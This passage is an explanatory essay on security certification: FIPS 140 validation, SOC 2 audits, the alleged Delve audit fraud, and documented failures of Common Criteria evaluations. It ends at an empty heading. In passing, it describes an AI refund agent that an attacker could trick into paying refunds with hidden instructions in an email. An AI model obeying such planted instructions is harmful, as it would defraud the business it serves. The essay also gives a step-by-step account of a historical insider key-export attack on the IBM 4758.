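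This test is weak against partial failures. Turan and colleagues give the example of a source that degrades from 8 bits per sample to 4, so that each sample has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the previous one. With a cutoff of six, the test would need about a million samples to detect the drop. The adaptive proportion test catches some of these failures. It counts how often a sample's value occurs in a window of 512 samples (1,024 for a binary source). At 8 bits per sample, a value should occur about twice, and 13 occurrences trigger an alarm. If the degraded source produced only sixteen equally likely values, the count would be about 32, and the test would almost certainly detect the failure in the first window.

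After a persistent failure, the source must stop producing output. However, neither continuous test holds samples back while it counts, so the module may already have used some bad ones before the alarm.

The whole method depends on four properties of a noise source. Somebody can explain where its unpredictability comes from, and a laboratory can check the explanation against physics or the design of the system. Its behaviour is stable over time; otherwise a million samples from this spring would be poor evidence about next winter. Only one property is at issue, how well an attacker could guess the output, and a single number measures it. And no outsider chooses the inputs, since the vendor must protect the noise source from adversarial influence as far as possible. (The refund agent, by contrast, exists to read text that outsiders have chosen.)

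### The queue

FIPS 140 validation has long had a reputation for being slow. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages between the laboratory's submission and the certificate, and a count of the entries on NIST's list for November 24, 2026 shows where modules wait.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of NIST's fee | NIST's billing office and the laboratory | 2 |
| Corrections after a quick first check | Laboratory | 15 |
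| Waiting for a reviewer to start | Government programme | 12 |
| Review | Government programme | 72 |
| Comments and replies | Laboratory or programme | 70 |
| Final check | Both | 3 |

Another eight modules were in the queue but not on public display, for a total of 182. About 50 of the 70 modules in the comment stage were waiting for their laboratories, so laboratories also cause some of the delay. One SK hynix disk drive had been waiting for a reviewer for more than fifteen months, since August 8, 2025.

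An Intel network module spent at least 341 days on the list before it reached the final check in May 2026, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that tracks certification records. It waited 250 of those days for review to begin. The review took 50 days, and the laboratory took 40 to reply to comments.

In an April 2026 draft guide with the same title as their status report, Celi and colleagues write that testing and validation have recently taken up to two years, while software makers release new versions in weeks or months. They blame limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. NIST had already automated the algorithm tests and the processing of entropy data, and is now automating parts of the module review. So the delays are mainly in the work that needs people to read and judge.

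In 2024 the programme shortened its queue by reviewing some submissions less thoroughly. From June 6 that year it offered interim validations for modules that it had received before January 1, 2024. Under NIST's terms, the laboratory signed a checklist of requirements and government staff reviewed the submission for completeness. The resulting certificate was marked as interim and lasted two years instead of five. A vendor could later submit a fuller report to gain the other three years. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* acknowledged that the less rigorous review meant "reduced assurance" and reported that the queue had improved greatly as a result. NIST also credits the interim option with greatly speeding up processing. A buyer who saw only that a module was "FIPS validated" would not know whether it had received the less rigorous review.

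Delays in validation can also harm security. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, examines OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025 with ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. OpenSSL's module received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. Until then, organisations required to use validated encryption could not get the new protection from OpenSSL's own module, while other users could get it immediately. Of 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst examined in December 2026, 23 covered either algorithm.

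Ivezic (2026) reported in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* on September 21, 2026 that certificates under the previous version of the standard were moving to NIST's historical list that day. Under the programme's rules, federal agencies can keep these modules in existing systems but, from September 22, cannot put them into new ones, even if nobody has found anything wrong with them.

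## How does a SOC 2 audit reach its opinion?

Unlike Common Criteria and FIPS 140, SOC 2 ends in an accountant's opinion on a company, such as the vendor that hosts the refund agent for its customers. The opinion covers the company's controls, which are the routines and safeguards it uses to reduce risk. For example, the company might require a second engineer to approve every code change, or close a departing employee's accounts within a day.

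### From management's claim to the opinion

SOC 2 is an "assertion-based" examination, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, so it starts with a claim by the company's management. Management writes a description of the system that covers the service, the software, people and suppliers behind it, and the company's promises to its customers. It then signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are good enough for the company to keep those promises.

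Management also chooses how much the audit covers. The AICPA, which writes the rules, groups its trust services criteria into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation). Every report covers security, and the other four are optional. The security category has 33 criteria, which accountants call the "common criteria". They are unrelated to the Common Criteria product standard, so "SOC 2 security criteria" is a safer name.

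The criteria are general. One requires the company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, but leaves the method open. The AICPA offers guidance in the form of "points of focus". Those in the 2022 revision include cutting off remote employees' access immediately when they leave, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. A company does not need a control for each point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. Management therefore designs its own controls, much as a Common Criteria vendor writes its own claims, but it cannot drop a security criterion.

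The auditor first considers whether the controls would meet the criteria if everyone followed them, then tests whether people do. The table shows how the four kinds of test apply to a manager's quarterly review of who has access to a system.

| Test | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the manager how the review works | People describe what they ought to do |
| Observation | Watches the manager carry out a review | It covers one occasion, and the manager knows the auditor is there |
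| Inspection | Reads the account list, the manager's sign-off and the removal requests | Somebody may have produced the records just for the audit |
| Reperformance | Compares the account list with the staff list and draws an independent conclusion | It takes the most time |

Inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control works, so auditors combine it with other tests. When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception in the report. The opinion can still be favorable despite an exception, because another control may cover the same risk.

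An unqualified opinion means the description was accurate and the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for particular criteria. An adverse opinion means the problems were too widespread for such an exception. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because there was not enough evidence.

A Type 1 report gives this opinion as of a single date and covers only whether the company had put suitably designed controls in place. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months. A company that wrote its access policy in March could get a clean Type 1 report dated March 31 before completing its first quarterly review.

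### An access review from claim to evidence

Suppose the refund agent's vendor has 120 accounts on the system that stores customers' emails. One control in management's description is that the head of engineering reviews all the accounts every quarter and removes those that people no longer need. The Type 2 period is calendar year 2026, so there should be four reviews. The auditor would typically test two of them.

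The auditor picks the second and third quarters. For the second, the auditor confirms that the account list came directly from the system and was complete, that the head of engineering signed it on June 29, and that the three accounts marked for removal no longer exist. The third-quarter sign-off is dated November 18, seven weeks late, so the auditor records an exception. Management replies in the report that the head of engineering was on leave. If tests show that the vendor also closes people's accounts within a day of their leaving, the auditor may well decide that the criterion is still met and give an unqualified opinion.

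Suppose instead that the vendor skipped one of the four reviews. An auditor who picks two at random has an even chance of missing it. An auditor can also miss failures in a larger sample. At a big company, the auditor might check 25 of several hundred leavers. If 5% of them kept their accounts too long, a sample of 25 would include none of those cases about 28% of the time.

Several risks remain even after two perfect reviews. The head of engineering may have approved 120 accounts in four minutes without considering any of them. The list may omit the access keys that programs use instead of passwords. An engineer who changes jobs in early July may keep the old access until the end of September. The review should also approve the refund agent's own account, since the agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but an attacker could misuse that access by sending an email with hidden instructions.

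### Other companies' controls

The vendor rents its model from one company and its servers from another. The usual way to deal with such suppliers is the carve-out method, in which the auditor leaves their controls outside the evaluation boundary and management's description lists the kinds of controls it assumes they have. The alternative, the inclusive method, brings the supplier's controls into the audit, but it requires the supplier to sign its own assertion and open its records to the auditor. A large cloud or model company has little reason to do that for one customer.

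The vendor still has to supervise its suppliers. The auditor may check that someone at the vendor obtained and read the model company's own SOC 2 report that year. That report would cover matters such as who can access the model company's servers, and its auditor may in turn have carved out a cloud host. The retailer could collect a clean report from every company in this chain even if no auditor had tried to trick the agent into paying a refund.

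A SOC 2 report usually lists the customer's duties as "complementary user entity controls", and the auditor assumes that customers carry them out. The vendor's list might require the retailer to remove its former staff from the system, set the refund limit and check the refund log every week. If an attacker got 300 refunds of $100 between two weekly checks, the retailer would lose $30,000 even if every control the auditor tested worked as described.

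The vendor could add the processing integrity category, which is the closest of the five to the retailer's worry because it concerns whether processing is accurate and authorised. The auditor would then test controls such as the $100 cap and perhaps a monthly check of refunds by a person. These tests would be useful, but the auditor would be testing whether the monthly check took place, not how many bad refunds the agent paid.

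The AICPA is revising the criteria. It published a draft in late October 2026 and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November it proposed changes to the separate criteria for management's description, as CPA Practice Advisor also reported. KPMG has told clients to expect the revised criteria to cover AI. (A separate AI certification, which the AICPA developed with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is in a pilot phase, according to the Journal of Accountancy.)

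### The Delve case

A SOC 2 opinion depends on management being honest and the auditor doing the tests. In 2026, an anonymous writer alleged that neither was true for hundreds of reports.

Delve is a San Francisco start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar audits. Such platforms store a company's policies, collect evidence and pass it to an independent audit firm. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to found Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The accelerator Y Combinator was one of its backers.

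In late December 2025, an anonymous emailer told Delve's customers that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik acknowledged to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but he called the email's claims falsified and assured customers that their reports were valid.

On March 19, 2026, a former customer writing as DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the leaked files. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff computers. DeepDelver alleges that customers contributed only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and a staff chart. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and conclusion before the customer had filled in even these. The passage on the cloud host's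 carved-out controls was the same for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, except for the host's name. One customer had replaced the standard description with a detailed one, but the tests and results still matched everyone else's.

Delve replied the next day. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company argued that overlap is natural because compliance platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls, and that customers review and finish its templates, which are "starting points only". Infinity Compliance quotes Delve as saying, "We have never signed an audit report." Delve says independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports.

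This is a reasonable explanation for identical controls, and even for identical tests, but not for identical results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak said that the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer in three months, independently of the others, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about half a percent. All 259 reports also contained the same grammatical error in the sentence explaining that there had been no security incidents.

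DeepDelver says that one customer's published report differed from its draft only in the auditor's signature, and that other customers' reports show the same pattern. If that is right, the auditors did not replace the prewritten results before signing, and either their own tests happened to confirm every result or they did not do the tests.

The allegations concern different links in the chain, and different records could confirm or refute each one.

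| Link | What DeepDelver alleges | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Description and assertion | Customers signed standard texts that did not match their systems | Customers' systems and policies |
| Evidence | Delve supplied ready-made minutes and security exercises for events that never took place | Customers' calendars, emails and logs |
| Tests and results | Delve wrote them in advance, and they were the same for everybody | Audit firms' working papers |
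| Opinion | Audit firms signed a conclusion that Delve had drafted before they saw any evidence | Editing history of the drafts; working papers |
| Check on the auditor | Firms that Delve presented as American operated from India through mailbox addresses | State licensing and peer review records |

On the first link, DeepDelver admits in the post that their own company adopted Delve's policies knowing they were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. DeepDelver was also an unhappy customer, and readers cannot check every screenshot. On the last link, work done in India would not by itself invalidate an audit. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that what matters is that a licensed accounting firm conducts the examination.

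The price that DeepDelver's company negotiated with Delve should have been a warning. Delve cut its SOC 2 price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned at most $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the test never took place, and Delve told the company that an automated scan was enough.

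### After the allegations

The founders maintained their denial in a video on April 3, 2026, describing the posts as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech reported. According to Infinity Compliance's summary, a statement the next day attributed Delve's earlier silence to forensic investigations, although the company had published a rebuttal on March 20.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory around the same time, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reproduces what it presents as a leaked message from Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, that reads "We have asked Delve to leave YC." DeepDelver's company had already stopped relying on Delve for its compliance. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that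 relied on flawed reports.

Law firms have also been investigating a data breach at Mercor. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes Mercor as a victim of its trust in Delve and treats the fraud as established. By early December 2026, however, no court, regulator or professional body appeared to have published a finding on whether DeepDelver's allegations against Delve or its auditors were true.

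In February 2026, weeks before DeepDelver's post, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, warned in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* that quick audits may reduce quality and objectivity. In May, the AICPA sent an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the new approach without mentioning Delve.

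The AICPA now tells reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied report can look plausible until someone compares it with another. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonably short, or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may pick about five audits by different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, designed without regard to each client's risks, count as "nonconforming". A firm that produces them may have to change its quality management or pay an outsider to review its finished work. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms, starting June 1.

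Firms undergo peer review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that passed in April 2026, just before the alert, may not face the new comparison until 2029. There are also many firms to check. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026), written for Delve's competitor Secureframe, identified 261 SOC 2 audit firms in the AICPA's peer review records.

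### What accountants claim for SOC 2

Clarence Chio (2026), who runs the software company Coverbase, concludes from the Delve affair that SOC 2 is broken. His article, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, points to the gap between a report and what is happening inside a vendor. Such a gap always exists. But if DeepDelver is right, the Delve reports broke the profession's rules, so they are poor evidence of what an honest audit achieves.

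The retailer could learn from an honest Type 2 report that the auditor tested two access reviews and that one was seven weeks late. A Common Criteria certificate would not include these details. SOC 2 also suits companies that change their software every day, because the auditor tests how they manage changes over several months instead of evaluating one frozen version. The controls it covers are worth checking, because an attacker may need no clever technique to get in through a forgotten account with a reused password.

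The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and the opinion covers nothing after the last day of the audit period. For the months since, the company may give a buyer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor gives assurance on it. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explained in a Journal of Accountancy podcast why a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Carl Mayes, another vice president, wants each audit to show "professional judgment, rigor, and client-specific tailoring".

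Buyers have to do some of the checking too. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never opened the company's report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, and the company, which had no penetration test, lost several deals.

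## Do certificates measure security or paperwork?

Delve's paperwork was allegedly false. Critics of security evaluation have long argued that even when everyone is honest, vendors earn certificates mainly by producing documents that reveal little about whether an attacker could get in.

In the National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), a panelist recalls the C2 ratings that the US government gave computer systems under the Orange Book, its standard before Common Criteria: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Others at the workshop warned of standards that make developers write enormous documents that hardly affect the software. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist and leading critic of Common Criteria, called the scheme sound and no worse than other kinds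 of inspection, but not cost-effective.

Critics of certification can point to several well-documented failures, but there is much less data on how often certification fails.

### The vendor picks the laboratory

Under the Orange Book, the US National Security Agency's own engineers examined products. A vendor needed a government sponsor and then often waited two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Common Criteria adopted a European arrangement in which vendors pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products and governments regulate the laboratories.

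Common Criteria vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Anderson and Fuloria's economic analysis *Certification and Evaluation* (2009) and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson's *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) criticise this arrangement because it gives vendors a reason to prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions and finish sooner. Strict laboratories complained to Murdoch and colleagues that they had lost business. Anderson and Fuloria compare the arrangement to English school-leaving exams, which competing companies sell to schools that choose the ones they think are easiest. FIPS 140 vendors also choose and pay their laboratories, and SOC 2 clients hire their own auditors.

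In Common Criteria, governments can counter this by reviewing the laboratory's report and by withdrawing a bad laboratory's licence. Neither Anderson and Fuloria in 2009 nor Murdoch and colleagues in 2012 knew of a laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in the products it had passed.

Governments may also have reasons not to challenge a questionable evaluation. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own manufacturers and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could not keep objecting without discrediting a laboratory it had licensed, so it gave in.

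There is little sign that buyers counter this by favouring certificates from strict laboratories. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 258 people, many of them recruited through Common Criteria conferences and user groups. Even in this sympathetic sample, one barrier to adoption was that the certificate is not a key driver of purchases. If certificates rarely win sales on their merits, a vendor who needs one for a government contract has little reason to pay for more than the minimum.

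### Who buys a lenient certificate

A certificate is informative only if good vendors get it more often than bad ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives this from Bayes' rule. Let t mean that a vendor is trustworthy and s that it has the seal. Seeing the seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if

P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

Suppose a buyer thinks that half of all vendors have sound security. If 80% of the sound vendors and 40% of the others hold a certificate, a certified vendor is sound with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If 80% of both groups hold one, the probability stays at 50%. If unsound vendors are more likely than sound ones to buy a certificate, the probability falls below 50%.

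Edelman found this last case among websites. TRUSTe sold sites privacy seals to display as reassurance to visitors. Like the laboratories, it took its fees from the companies it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor to judge which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software gave a new email address to each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also took the programs a site offered and installed them on virtual computers to look for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely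 as a trustworthy one to hold TRUSTe's seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be consistent with his findings, because a seal that attracts bad applicants can improve each site and still leave certified sites worse than average. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe promised only that sites met its privacy rules, though visitors probably did not make that distinction.

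A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its certified sites did somewhat better than uncertified ones, so certification itself was not the problem. The factor of 2.2 does not carry over to security evaluations, which involve far more scrutiny than TRUSTe applied. The condition still applies to them, and it becomes harder to meet when a vendor can get the same certificate by claiming less.

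### The PIN terminal and the paperclip

The most quoted failure in certification is the Ingenico i3300, a payment terminal into which British shoppers typed their PINs. The Protection Profile for such devices required them to resist attackers attaching a bug to record PINs. According to Anderson and Fuloria, a successful attack on one terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000.

Murdoch and colleagues cut a small hole in a payment terminal's case and hooked a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back of the terminal had room to hide the recording device. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

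Nobody would tell the researchers which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and they could not get the report. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade association, APACS, ran the scheme itself and called the devices "Common Criteria evaluated". Patel, like many others, wrongly describes the terminal as certified.

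This makes the case weaker evidence against Common Criteria than its fame suggests, and better evidence for government review. Because the results were secret and no certifier was involved, the laboratory risked neither its licence nor its reputation. GCHQ, the British agency in charge of Common Criteria, disclaimed responsibility but did not stop the banks from using the Common Criteria name. Meanwhile, banks cited the system's security when they refused to refund customers who reported fraud.

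### A sound box with unsound software

Banks used the IBM 4758 to store cryptographic keys, and it was the first device certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140. To open it, a thief had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation did not cover IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, the software that ran on the device and controlled which operations a bank employee could carry out.

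The software was supposed to prevent any single employee from learning a valuable key. It protected keys with triple-DES, which applies the older DES cipher three times. A triple-DES key of the kind used here has a left half L and a right half R, each 56 bits long, and turns a message m into

c = E_L(D_R(E_L(m)))

where E is DES encryption and D is DES decryption. If L and R are equal, the decryption cancels the first encryption and leaves ordinary DES. This was deliberate, because it kept the device compatible with older equipment. Attackers could already break a 56-bit key by trying every possibility, so the software refused to release a 112-bit key encrypted under a 56-bit one. Murdoch and colleagues explain how an insider could get around the rule:

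1. The insider has the device generate two DES keys, each stored as a triple-DES key with identical halves.
2. The insider finds the value of both by brute force, which took two days in 2001.
3. The software does not bind the two halves of a key together, so the insider joins the left half of one key to the right half of the other. The device treats the result as a full-strength 112-bit key.
4. The insider asks the device to export the bank's most valuable keys, encrypted under the new key, and then decrypts them.

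The insider has to try at most 2 × 2^56 = 2^57 keys instead of 2^112, and never touches the mesh or the epoxy. Anderson and Fuloria say that most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate covered only the hardware.

Two certified parts can also fail when combined. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes Athena's IDProtect, a certified smart card that leaked information about its secret keys through the time it took to sign data. The card used a certified Atmel library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The library's Security Target described both, and the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake.

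### Assuming the attacker away

In 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* found that the Protection Profile behind the certificate was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone they did not trust completely. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out that the profile applied to networks only if one management ran the whole network under the same constraints.

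Shapiro goes too far in claiming that an EAL4 evaluation "is not required to examine the software at all". Evaluators test the running product at every level, and at EAL4 the vendor must also give them source code. Shapiro's point about the profile is much stronger, because testing cannot make up for assuming that nobody is attacking. Shapiro conceded that commercial versions of Unix had no better certification.

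The same thing can happen in smaller products, such as a network camera that Janovsky and colleagues mention. According to its certification report, attackers cannot connect a malicious device to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, where most people would expect an attack to begin.

Anderson and Fuloria give a subtler example. Iceland set up a national medical database in the late 1990s, and its Security Targets covered passwords and audit logs but avoided detail on inference controls, which stop a user from identifying a patient by combining several permitted queries. Inference control mattered most to patients, but it is a hard problem, whereas passwords are easy to specify and test.

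### What the Ware Report had asked for

The people who first proposed security certification would have expected these problems. In 1970, a task force under Willis Ware reported to the US Department of Defense on how to protect classified information in shared computers. It wanted experts to test each system on behalf of the authority that ran it. It also doubted that tests could show whether the boundary between certified and uncertified parts would hold, and that boundary failed in the IBM 4758.

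Ware's group proposed three kinds of certification. Design certification would establish that a system's safeguards work and are adequate together. Installation certification would check each site, including the staff's procedures and the communication lines. Recertification would follow periodically, as circumstances required. Murdoch and colleagues point out that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 provide only design certification. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit is closer to the other two, since the auditor examines a running service and usually returns the next year. However, SOC 2 has no equivalent of the design tests.

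The retailer could therefore buy a refund agent with an excellent design certificate, then raise the refund limit from $100 to $5,000 and give all staff the administrator's password. Under Ware's scheme, someone would have inspected the system on site.

### Nine ways for an evaluation to go wrong

Economists explain why laboratories and vendors might cut corners. Patel describes what goes wrong during the evaluation itself, in nine classes ordered by the stages of the evaluation. The table lists the classes and who mostly bears the cost of each.

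| Stage | What goes wrong | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary takes in parts the vendor cannot document, or leaves out parts that customers rely on | Vendor if too broad, customer if too narrow |
| Choice of profile | The product lacks something the Protection Profile demands | Vendor |
| Claims | The product behaves differently from its Security Target | Vendor |
| Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict | Vendor and laboratory |
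| Cryptography | The vendor cannot account for algorithms or random numbers that came from a supplier | Vendor |
| Functional tests | Testers cover some behaviour thoroughly and some thinly | Customer |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Customer |
| Instructions | The manual does not lead to the certified configuration, or nobody reads it | Both |
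| After certification | The product and its settings change | Customer |

Failures that cost the vendor money tend to come to light because the evaluation stalls until somebody fixes them, but a certificate can be valid despite failures that cost the customer money.

Functional tests, for example, cover a router's encrypted connections less thoroughly when it acts as a client than when it acts as a server. A client starts connections and a server accepts them, and a router may have to do both. Testing the server side is routine because the evaluator's own computer starts the connections and can vary every detail. To test the client side, the evaluator has to make the router start connections with chosen settings, and many products offer no convenient way to do that. Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device.

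Some evidence also depends on trust in the evaluator. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows only that the connection closed, so the certifier has to rely on the evaluator's notes to know why.

Patel's account rests partly on one evaluator's work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how common each failure is. In Patel's view, vendors could prevent seven of the nine classes by making better decisions before the evaluation starts. The exceptions are vulnerability analysis and the changes after certification, which Patel traces to the evaluation model itself. (One consequence is the choice between patching a product and keeping it certified.)

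### What the vulnerability records show

To see how often certified products have turned out to be vulnerable, Janovsky and colleagues downloaded the public records of all Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. They then searched for the same products in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws. Their software compared product names and required the same vendor and main version number. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

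They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active and 274 archived certificates, about 7% of the total. This figure is much too low, because the software found an entry in the database's product list for only 684 of the certificates. The other 87% could not have produced a match, whatever their flaws. Among those 684, 53% had a known vulnerability, but that figure is probably too high, since products often get an entry because somebody has reported a flaw in them. The true rate could lie anywhere between 7% and 53%.

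Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product received its certificate. Critics quote this number, but it means little by itself because it depends on how long people go on using and studying a product, and nobody would expect a laboratory to find every flaw that researchers discover over the next ten years. The other 41% look worse because they were public before the certificate was issued, but the matching software could not determine whether the certified version already included a patch or whether the flaw was outside the evaluation boundary.

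The flaws were of ordinary types, similar to those in open-source software. The most common were buffer overflows (writing past the end of a reserved area of memory) and poor input checking.

### Do higher levels help?

If deeper evaluation works, products at higher levels should have fewer flaws, or less serious ones. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same products. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. They measured severity as the average score of a product's vulnerabilities on the industry's standard ten-point scale.

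| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Version control: methods | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Version control: items covered | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level was almost unrelated to the number of known vulnerabilities, but products at higher levels had less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call this second relationship strong, which overstates it. The correlation is −0.28, which squares to about 0.08, so the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking.

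Version control, which means keeping exact records of the parts and versions that make up the product, is the closest thing in the table to paperwork. It correlates with lower severity as strongly as vulnerability analysis does. Good records may prevent serious flaws, but the standard bundles its requirements into levels, so a product with strict version control usually also had a deeper vulnerability analysis. We can't separate their effects using these correlations.

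Handling of reported flaws correlates positively with the number of flaws on record. A vendor that promises to receive and fix reports may well have more of them on record because it publishes them. The statistical test covered only negative correlations, so it could not have confirmed this positive one.

Other differences between products could produce or hide such patterns, a problem called confounding. Suppose deeper evaluation halves the number of flaws, from 200 to 100 in an operating system and from 4 to 2 in a simple network switch. If makers of operating systems choose EAL4 and makers of switches choose EAL2, the EAL4 products will have 25 times as many flaws as the EAL2 ones (100 versus 4), even though the deeper evaluation worked. Confounding can also make certification look more effective than it is, since a company careful enough to seek a high level might have written better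 code anyway. Researchers also look harder at popular products, so they may find more of the flaws in them.

The near-zero correlation is also weak evidence because at least 2,500 of the 2,927 products had no known vulnerability, many of them because the database does not list them. The correlation with severity uses only the few hundred products with a known vulnerability. The study does not compare certified products with uncertified ones, so it cannot show whether certification reduces vulnerabilities.

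Janovsky and colleagues also left out smart cards, for which they found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the database. They attribute the low number to an industry that does not usually report flaws there. According to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), smart cards hold 32% of all certificates and 72% of the active ones at EAL4 and above. The vulnerability study therefore provides the least evidence about the products most likely to undergo a deep evaluation.

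The researchers found more damaging evidence against the schemes when they read 25 maintenance updates for products with vulnerabilities. These updates extend a certificate to a slightly changed product. One vendor had left a vulnerable feature in place and added instructions to the manual to keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the certified boundary, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

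### ROCA

One of those two smart-card vulnerabilities was ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017. It affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that had been certified at high levels, where the vulnerability analysis is meant to cover attackers with high attack potential.

The chips generated keys for RSA, a method of signing and encrypting data that relies on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, and anyone who can recover the primes from it can forge the owner's signature. Infineon's library chose primes with a hidden pattern, which made recovering them far easier than it should have been. The keys still worked, so a laboratory checking whether signatures were correct would have missed the defect, which showed only in the statistical properties of the public keys.

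The certificates could have helped contain ROCA, though they did not prevent it. On June 20, 2017, EU governments received an incident report from an Austrian provider that named two affected products and the company that had integrated them, but not Infineon. Estonia's national identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

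Janovsky and colleagues later traced the flaw through the public documents. Their software linked 16 certificates directly to it and found 119 more that cited those 16. In *Chain of trust*, they report that 77 certified products depended on one of the chips with the faulty library, more than on any other product in the system. Finding Estonia's card still took some expert judgement, because it was linked only indirectly to the products in the Austrian report.

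### Do audited companies have fewer breaches?

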